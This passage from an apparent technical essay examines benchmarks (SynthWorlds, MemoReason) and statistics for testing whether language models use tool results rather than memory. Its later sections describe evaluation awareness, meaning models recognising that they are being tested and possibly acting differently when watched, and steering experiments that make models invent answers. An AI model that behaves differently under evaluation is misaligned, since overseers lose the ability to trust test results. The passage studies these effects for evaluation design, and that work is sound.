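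The agents' written reasoning helps to explain the gap. One agent heading for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and probably had useful links, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Gu and colleagues counted the steps in which an agent named an entity it hadn't yet seen. When the names were real and the agents saw only links, GPT-5-mini did this in 48% of steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When the page text was available, the rates fell to 35% and 15%. The rates were zero when the names were invented.

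These agents used their tools properly in both worlds. They used memory to choose which link to try, but they still brought up the page by clicking it. A performance gap between the two worlds in a task like this therefore measures how much harder the same tools are to use in an unfamiliar world, and doesn't show that a model ignores its tools.

### MemoReason

Tighidet and colleagues used no tools in their benchmark, MemoReason, published in September 2026. Each prompt contains one document and one question about it. The documents are the opening sections of 100 articles and news reports on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Each has 12 questions and ten invented variants, which makes 12,000 pairs.

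Unlike SynthWorlds, MemoReason also replaces quantities, so each document needs its own rules for the new numbers. If a report lists fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the invented numbers must also add up. The "ten" in "among the ten selected" can't become "one". Events must stay in order, and new values must be fairly close to the old ones, to avoid implausible results such as a person living to 800. A solver finds numbers that satisfy all the rules. The annotators also softened descriptions that would give the original away, such as "the greatest sprinter".

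Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and answers. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking them and had to correct nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs, which suggests that testers shouldn't leave this work to a model alone.

The four kinds of question are extractive questions, which have answers that the document states outright, and questions that require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. Within each kind, some answers change when the names and numbers change, some stay the same, and some questions have no answer in the document. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when invented material replaced the real material. The last column covers wrong answers to reasoning questions and gives the share that repeated the real-world answer.

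| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same | Extractive, answer changes | Wrong answers that repeated the real one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −3.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | −7.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | −7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | −5.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −6.5 | −4.2 | −5.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −6.5 | −0.5 | −4.2 | 1.1 |
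| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.6 | +1.5 | −1.9 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.5 |

All nine models had statistically significant losses in accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers change. But at most 3.2% of their failures matched the real-world answer, such as the real date of a moon landing, as they would if a model had skipped the document and relied on memory. Four models were also tested with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates replaced, which leaves the cue for recall in place. The rate didn't rise much, and was between 1.95% and 3.22%.

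It is unclear what else could cause the losses. Tighidet and colleagues describe a bias toward familiar material, but some of their results fit that explanation poorly. Accuracy generally changed much less when the answer stayed the same, although those documents were just as unfamiliar. In that case, two of the nine models gained slightly and only three had a significant loss. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data can be searched, documents with more common names didn't show larger losses (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This test is weak because all the subjects are famous.

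Mistakes in the variants might account for part of the loss. A faulty rule can make the reference answer wrong in the invented versions while the original stays right. Such errors would mainly affect the questions whose answers change, and would lower the scores of strong and weak models by similar amounts, as happened here. One audit found 15 flawed questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the annotators corrected them before release. Reading the variants that every strong model failed would show whether any others remain.

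Such flaws have misled researchers before. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which adding one irrelevant remark to a school mathematics problem caused models to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 such remarks, but a second model judged only 117 truly irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Accuracy fell more when a sensible reader might have taken the remark into account.

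Longer reasoning didn't remove the loss in MemoReason. GPT-OSS-20B had an overall gap of 3.10 points at low reasoning effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, and the differences between these gaps are not significant.

The overall gap also does not show the relative change in error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy across all questions fell 3.37 points, from 95.67% to 92.30%. Its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, a factor of 1.78, which was the largest relative increase among the nine models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap of only 1.37 points, but it was wrong about a fifth of the time in both versions.

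### Replacing only some of the entities

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 90% of the entities in each document. In six of the seven models tested, accuracy was lowest when 50% or 80% of the entities were replaced, then recovered slightly. This suggests that familiarity was not the only influence, since accuracy should otherwise have fallen steadily as more entities were replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% with no replacements to 91.88% at 80%, and rose to 92.30% when every entity was invented.

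A half-renamed document contains altered facts as well as invented ones. If Toyota keeps its name but gets a new founder and founding year, the document contradicts what the model remembers. Once the name changes too, the contradiction disappears. This would explain the recovery, but the recovery is small (0.42 to 0.87 points), and Tighidet and colleagues don't claim it is statistically significant. The seventh model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, hardly changed between its lowest point and full replacement.

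Testers should rename either everything or nothing. Renaming a company but keeping its real headquarters, founder and products would mix two effects that the matched pair is supposed to separate.

Replacing names and numbers separately did not consistently show which change affects accuracy more. On 400 questions whose answers stay the same, new names alone lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.78 points, while new numbers and dates alone had no clear effect. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.45 points with new numbers and dates alone, but new names alone had no clear effect.

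### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

In the reading condition of SynthWorlds, the models had every document they needed and did as well or better with invented names. In MemoReason, the models also had the whole document but did worse with invented names. The choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference, because the same two gpt-oss models had opposite results on the two benchmarks.

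| | SynthWorlds, reading condition | MemoReason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ten pages, newly written for both versions | One existing text, edited for the invented version |
| Questions | Chains of two to four linked facts | Extraction, arithmetic, time and inference |
| Numbers | Dates shifted by 39 years, other quantities left out | All numbers and dates replaced |
| Scoring | Word overlap (F1) | Exact match, then a judge model |
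| Smaller gpt-oss model | 10.3 points higher with invented names | 3.1 points lower with invented names |
| Larger gpt-oss model | 9.2 points higher with invented names | 3.4 points lower with invented names |

The replaced numbers are an obvious possible cause of lower scores in the fictional worlds. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers. MemoReason follows GSM-Symbolic's method. They tested 20 models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The changed problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this explained half of the remaining cases.

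Larger numbers can't explain most of the drop in MemoReason, though. Its new values stay near the old ones, and the biggest losses came on inference questions, which aren't mainly about numbers. Scores on these fell by 7.4 to 15.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 7.2 for arithmetic. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) also found a drop when it changed only the characters' names in 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes of dialogue. The base model and three larger models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average, although they were still given the dialogue and plot. A model trained for the task kept its accuracy.

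The origin of the text seems a more likely reason. MemoReason's real versions are mostly Wikipedia passages that the models have probably seen word for word in training, while its invented versions are edited copies. A passage may be easier for a model to follow if its exact sentences were in the training data. Gu and colleagues created new text for both versions in SynthWorlds, so the real version had familiar names but no familiar sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but one could do so by rewriting MemoReason's real passages in new words and measuring the gap again.

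Gu and colleagues suggest that models scored much higher with invented names in SynthWorlds because memories of the real entities distracted them from the documents. Scoring may also explain the gap. A model can refer to a real place or person by a name that differs from the reference answer, which lowers its F1 score. For an invented entity such as Altheon Metronis, it has seen only the name in the document. A judge model that accepts equivalent answers, like the one in MemoReason, would reduce this difference.

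The two results are compatible if the effect of familiar names depends on the task. Following links between supplied pages seems to require little outside knowledge, and memorized facts may even interfere. Knowing the subject may help more with inference about a single dense passage. A tester therefore can't apply the gap from either benchmark to a different tool, and has to measure it using matched real and fictional versions of the task in question.

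### Paired differences and resampling by document

The gaps in these experiments are often only a few percentage points, so the conclusion can depend on how the tester calculates uncertainty. In a hypothetical test of 200 matched pairs, a model gets 180 answers right with the real names and 170 with the invented ones, a gap of 5 points. If the tester treats the two scores as coming from unrelated tests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

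That calculation ignores the pairing. Suppose the model got 166 pairs right in both versions and 16 wrong in both. Only the other 18 pairs contribute to the gap, 14 where just the real version was right and 4 where just the invented one was. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the real-name score minus the invented-name score on pair *i*, so that it is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference over *n* pairs is

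SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

The paired standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 for the unpaired calculation, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 9.1. The same answers now give fairly good evidence of a gap. Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard in both versions, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing one model's results on two versions.

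A rough calculation from the published intervals in SynthWorlds, treating the scores as independent, puts the 4.0-point widening of the gap under one-step retrieval between about 0 and 8 points, and the 5.2-point narrowing under interleaved retrieval between about 1 and 9.5. A paired calculation would probably give tighter ranges. The gap widened in all four models under one-step retrieval, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but in three of them it widened by at most slightly more than GPT-5-mini's 4.0 points.

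Tighidet and colleagues have ten invented variants for each real question. They average the ten scores and subtract the real-name score, which gives one difference per question (negative when the invented version is harder). Comparing the pairs also shows that new names sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one and sometimes do the reverse, so a gap is the net effect of both changes. For the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right with real names, it got 5.51% of the variants wrong. Of the variants it got right, 2.07% had a real version that it got wrong.

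Questions about the same document aren't independent, however. If one article is confusing, the model may fail several of its 12 questions, and if one replacement rule is faulty, all ten variants may suffer. MemoReason has 12,000 pairs but only 100 documents. To allow for this, Tighidet and colleagues resample whole documents, a method called a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
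2. Keep all the questions and variants that belong to each drawn document.
3. Calculate the average difference.
4. Repeat this many times, usually thousands, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Miller gives a formula that serves the same purpose without resampling. With *c* standing for a document and *d̄* for the average difference over all *n* pairs,

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>*c*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*) )² )

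The inner sum adds up the deviations within one document before squaring, so the result is large when they all have the same sign and small when they cancel out. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without it.

A mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline for each document, is a common alternative to Miller's correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two match if questions are equally correlated within every document. If some documents have near-duplicate questions and others don't, Miller's correction is safer because it works directly from the data.

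Questions about a small fictional world also share facts, so more questions about Tarnholt's seven entities would barely narrow the uncertainty. The tester should instead generate many separate small worlds, give each one a real-name twin, and resample by world.

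## What a good score shows about grounding and what it does not

The model in the made-up scoring example answered 92% of questions about invented companies with the `lookup` tool and none without it, and 91% of its answers followed the swapped values. A developer who wants to know how the model will behave in a product has to draw several conclusions in turn, and the evidence gets weaker with each:

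1. In this test, the answers depended on the values that the tool returned. The swap shows this directly, as long as the log reveals no leak.
2. The model would do about as well on new questions from the same generator. This depends on the number of questions and of separate worlds.
3. It would do about as well on real records that it has never seen, such as customers' orders. This depends on how closely the invented records resemble real ones in length, layout and untidiness.
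4. It would do about as well on records about things it already knows.

A good test can support the first three conclusions. Together they mean that the model can find a value and use it when its memory holds no conflicting value. The fourth conclusion requires evidence that a test with invented entities can't provide.

### Familiar entities

To get a value through a tool, the model has to call the tool and then use what comes back:

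P(value comes from the tool) = P(call) × P(use, given a call)

In the scoring example, the share of answers that came from the tool was 94.5% × 97.4%, or 92%. Both factors may change when the question is about Microsoft. The model may skip the tool because it has already learned about the company in training, or it may call the tool but answer with a remembered value instead of the returned one. If it called the tool for 60% of such questions and used the returned value in 90% of those cases, only 54% of its answers would come from the tool.

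Accuracy might hardly fall, because many of the remembered answers would be right. The user would suffer mainly when a fact had changed since the model's training, and such changes are a common reason for providing a tool.

The models in MemToC readily followed tool results about real entities, even false ones, so the larger danger may be that models skip the call, which MemToC doesn't test. SynthWorlds and MemoReason found gaps in opposite directions, so there is no standard correction for familiar names. The tester has to ask matched questions about real and invented companies, let the model decide whether to call the tool, and count the calls in each version.

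### Whether the tool is right

A swap in an invented company's record can't show whether a model would notice a false value, because nothing contradicts either headcount.

Altered facts about well-known entities can test whether a model notices errors in what a tool returns. An invented world can too, if the errors are inconsistencies within that world. For example, the tool could return a headcount of 4,173 for the fictional company Tarnholt, along with department headcounts that add up to 3,600. It could also return a six-digit badge number when its description specifies five digits. The model can notice these errors without remembering anything about the company. A tester should include sound records as well, because otherwise a model that flags every record will look careful.

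### The rest of a long answer

A model asked for Tarnholt's headcount may answer, "Tarnholt Freight employs 4,173 people. It has grown steadily over the past decade and is known for its reliable service." If the record contains only the headcount, swapping in a different number would change the first sentence but not the unsupported claims in the second.

Even a low rate of unsupported claims adds up over a long answer. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims is fully supported only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). A test that asks only for single values would miss most of this effect.

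With a fictional knowledge base, the tester can run a stricter check by changing every field in the record at once, asking for the same summary again and comparing the two answers claim by claim. A claim that stays the same didn't depend on any of the values, so the tester should check where it came from. Some of these claims will be harmless, such as that Tarnholt carries freight, which the name implies, but others, such as the steady growth, will be inventions.

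Links between facts need support too. Suppose the records show a series of late deliveries by Tarnholt and, a week later, a cancelled contract with Brindlow Glass. "Brindlow left because of the delays" contains two supported facts and an unsupported cause. *GroundEval* (2026), an evaluation system for agents that work with event logs, accepts a causal claim only if the two events share an identifier, such as a ticket number. It scores the agent's search separately from the answer, checking whether the agent retrieved evidence for both the cause and the effect. An agent can therefore answer correctly and still fail because it never looked up one of the events.

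A check on claims about cause works better in an invented company, because the tester decides what caused what and can record it as a fact. In a real company, a shared ticket number doesn't prove that one event caused another.

### Trained knowledge in the reasoning

A model needs trained knowledge to answer any question about Tarnholt, if only to understand what a headcount is, and it often needs more. For example, if the database records that a parcel left on 28 February 2028 and arrived on 1 March, the model has to supply the fact that 2028 is a leap year to work out that the trip took two days.

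Let *R* be the tool return, *W* the model's weights and *A* the answer:

*A* = *f*(*R*, *W*)

A successful swap shows that the answer, *A*, changes with what the tool returns, *R*, but not that *A* would stay the same if the model's weights, *W*, held different knowledge. If the tester moves the departure date to 27 February, the correct answer changes to three days, but the model still has to know that the year is a leap year.

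A model may read an organisation's data correctly but fail to apply its rules. For example, if the tool for Tarnholt, a fictional organisation, returns a delivery policy that counts only working days, the model may still count every day. A tester can check for this by asking the same question under two invented policies and seeing whether the answer changes with the policy. For most uses, there is no reason to want a model that uses no trained knowledge.

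### How models process unfamiliar names

A model might also handle "Tarnholt Freight" differently from "Microsoft" before it reads any record. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has found such a difference. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text, for signs that the model recognises a name.

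They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a large set of components, of which only a few are active at a time. For each component, they calculated a separation score:

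*s* = *f*<sub>unknown</sub> − *f*<sub>known</sub>

Here *f* is the share of known or unknown names on which the component is active. A component active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Across all four types of entity, some components were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

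To find out whether these components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations while the model was answering. This method, called steering, adds a multiple *α* of a component's direction *d* to the activations *x*:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *αd*

On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every time, and adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but it made up an answer when the "known" direction was added. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

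The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activations, so it may exaggerate how much the component matters in normal use. A second intervention partly addresses this concern. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer far less often.

They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. The parts of the model that normally fetch remembered facts about an entity attended less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less even to known names. That could make a model worse at handling invented names, but copying a headcount from a record may rely on other parts of the model.

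Most of the unknown entities in these experiments were real ones that the models knew too little about. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) tested fictional entities directly, using pairs of questions that differ only in the entity, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The fictional names came from FictionalQA, the dataset by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

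The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the fictional and real versions in 64 pairs, then used it to steer Qwen3-4B on 128 other pairs. In some middle layers, adding this difference made the model decline more often, including on questions about real entities that it should have answered. Subtracting it made the model decline less often when the entity was fictional. Random directions had no such effect. A direction calculated from unmatched sets of questions had a weaker effect than one from the pairs, which further supports changing only the name.

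The direction marks more than unfamiliar names. Itai and colleagues calculated a second direction from harmful and harmless requests, and the two overlapped slightly. Without steering, Qwen3-4B said it didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton. When they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model claimed that an actress named Emily Lacey had played her. Both names were fictional. Subtracting the direction seems to have weakened a general tendency to decline.

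### When a familiar name turns off caution

Research from 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, shows how familiarity could affect that tendency. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that components for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and that components for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

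When the researchers then strengthened the "known answer" components as the model was asked about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those components when it was asked about Jordan sometimes led to uncertain answers. But activating the "unknown name" components wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, so the account is incomplete.

Recognising a name is also different from knowing the fact being asked about. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one he didn't write. Its components for known answers were weakly active, probably because it recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these components strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

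This suggests that invented names would hide one kind of failure in tool use. A model asked about Tarnholt may call `lookup` because nothing turns off its default caution. When asked for an obscure figure about Microsoft, the same model may recognise the company and answer without calling the tool, even if it never learned the figure. Its score on invented companies would then overstate how often it looks up facts about real ones. The score could also be too low, if unfamiliar names made the model decline to answer even with the record in its context.

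Neither effect is established, because none of these experiments gave the model a tool and all the models are small or old by current standards. The findings are a good reason to compare how many tool calls a model makes for matched real and invented names, but we can't use them to predict the size of the difference.

### Could odd names reveal that the model is being tested?

If a model recognised the Tarnholt world as a test, it might look things up more carefully than it would for a customer. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Nobody seems to have measured whether fictional names cause it, so any argument that they do must rely on indirect evidence.

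Models can often tell that a name is made up when asked, as Llama-3.3-70B did with most of the invented entities in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. But they might not notice an invented name in the middle of a task. Even if they did, they might not take it as a sign of a test, since most customers and suppliers in a real company's database are also unknown to them.

Models can also recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked them questions about where each had come from. A model that guessed would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 50% of the time. The 12 models' rates ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

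Using real names did not keep models from identifying tests. BrowseComp asks difficult web-search questions about real subjects, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classed every transcript from it as a test. The form of a question may therefore be a stronger sign of a test than the names in it. Another task, set in a business, ended with a notice that someone would grade the final message. Opus and Gemini treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 still classed it as a practical task. A tester can easily leave out such notices.

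These figures show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks such as "I think you're testing me" in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange.

If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts. The activations might reflect differences in style rather than the idea of a test, since the ordinary prompts came from chats and the test prompts from benchmarks. But when four of the models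 were steered toward the activations typical of test prompts, three mentioned tests more often, which suggests that these activations are related to the idea of a test.

#### Realistic names and realistic tasks

Some evaluators assume that names matter. The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) scores the realism of test scenarios out of 10 and suggests 4 to 6 for those with somewhat generic organisation names, such as "Tech Company" or "Social Media Corp". It also marks down tool results whose format doesn't match real systems. These criteria are based on judgement about what might raise suspicion, not on measurement.

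The closest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool that uses one model to invent scenarios for testing another. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenario instructions, often adding specific and varied names and places. They also removed wording that implied a lack of oversight, and they made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. In Claude models, the rewriting reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%. A filter for unrealistic behaviour by the testing model reduced them by 37.2%, and the two together reduced them by 47.3%. It is unknown how much of the reduction from rewriting was due to the names.

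Anthropic found that, with the changes, some models missed the subtler opportunities for bad behaviour. A model in a tool test could likewise miss Tarnholt's headcount if the tester surrounds it with pages of realistic but irrelevant records.

One advantage of a lookup test over tests of dangerous behaviour is that its requests resemble ordinary work, where people ask for badge numbers and headcounts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between a model's suspicion of the task and its suspicion of the environment, such as an implausible tool result. They ran everyday coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code in a realistic simulation. Models then compared a simulated transcript with a real one and tried to pick the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. In the same simulation, tasks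 that offered a chance to sabotage safety research looked more like tests than real use did.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Eight open-weight reasoning models gave similar answers on four benchmarks of safety, moral and political questions whether or not they mentioned a test during the run. None of these benchmarks measured tool use, where recognising a test might lead a model to make an extra call.

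The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A tester could give the same records three sets of names: real but obscure companies, plausible inventions such as Tarnholt Freight, and strange ones such as the Zogloxians. The questions, layout and instructions would stay the same. The tester would first count the tool calls, then ask the model in a separate conversation whether the transcript came from a test. If only the strange names raised suspicion, testers could solve the problem by choosing plausible ones.

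### Does passing through a tool justify a claim?

A separate objection is that an answer isn't worth believing just because it came from the tool. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make this argument in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They say that a claim has warrant if a chain of acceptable inferences connects it to observations. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly warranted claim passes through a trusted interface and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, without any new observation or validated rule of inference.

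The main example is a tool called `risk_assessor`, which prompts a second language model to judge how risky a task is. The second model returns "High risk", and the agent's software stores this as a tool result, just as it would store a figure from a database. The first model then bases its recommendation on that result, so the recommendation seems to rest on evidence when it rests only on another model's output.

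Romanchuk and Bondar turn this into a theorem about systems that meet three conditions:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and tool results as the same kind of claim.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. Claims generated by a model can affect which claims the system asserts.

Suppose the agent makes a claim *p*₁ and sends it to a tool that contains another language model, which returns *p*₂. By the second condition, *p*₂ counts as an observation, and by the third, it can help decide whether the system asserts *p*₁. Text generated by one model can therefore help license a claim generated by another. The paper calls this inevitable self-licensing and argues that a better model can't remove it, because the problem is how the system classifies its inputs.

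The warning is sound, but the theorem proves less than its name suggests. It shows that one model's output can influence the standing of another model's claim. This is circular only if the model assessing the claim has no independent grounds. That model may have read a document the other never saw, or someone may have checked its past assessments against later events. Its output can then be good evidence, as a second doctor's opinion can be.

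The proposed remedy is to label tools by type. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should not count as observations. `lookup` is an observer under this scheme, so the main complaint doesn't apply to it. The scheme slightly overstates the reliability of databases, though, because whoever entered the records may have made a mistake.

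A defender of fictional knowledge bases can reply that they are used to test whether a model's answer depends on what the tool returns, not whether the returned information is true. Deciding whether to believe that information requires evaluating the database.

This reply answers the objection if it is aimed at the test, but not if it is aimed at how people may use the score. "Grounded" sounds close to "true", and a company could easily advertise a high swap-following rate as proof of reliable answers. If its engineers later replaced the database with a model that estimates headcounts, the rate could stay the same. To check for this problem, a tester can return the same value through two tools, one described as the staff register and the other as a model's estimate, and see whether the answer tells the user which source the value came from.

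Romanchuk and Bondar also object to using one language model to judge another, for the same reason. A fictional knowledge base does not need a model as judge when the answer is a single value, because a program can compare the answer with the stored fact.

### Permitted conclusions

Each row of the table assumes that the tester has ruled out the leaks and scoring errors that would spoil the observation itself.

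| Observation | Conclusion supported | Conclusion not supported | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly with the tool and never without it | Access to the knowledge base supplies the answers | The model called the tool every time | A full log of calls and opened files |
| Answers about invented entities follow swapped values | The answers depend on the stored values | The model will look up and use values for familiar entities | Optional tool calls on matched real and invented entities, plus altered facts |
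| The model follows almost every swap | It uses a return that nothing contradicts | It can tell a correct return from a false one | Correct and false returns about known facts, and invented records that contradict themselves |
| A long answer contains the right value | That value came from the record, if it follows a swap | The record supports the rest of the answer | A swap of every field, with a check of each claim and each causal link |
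| The model solves problems that combine several returned facts | It can reason with what the tool returns | Its reasoning uses no trained knowledge | The same problem under two different invented rules |
| Scores are equal for real and invented names | Names make little difference to the score on this task | The model calls its tools equally often in both versions | A comparison of the two sets of logs |
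| The model never mentions a test | It voiced no suspicion | It didn't recognise the test | Questions about the transcript afterward, with transcripts of real use for comparison |
| Answers follow a tool that contains another language model | The answers depend on that model's output | The output is true or justified | A check of the output against independent records |
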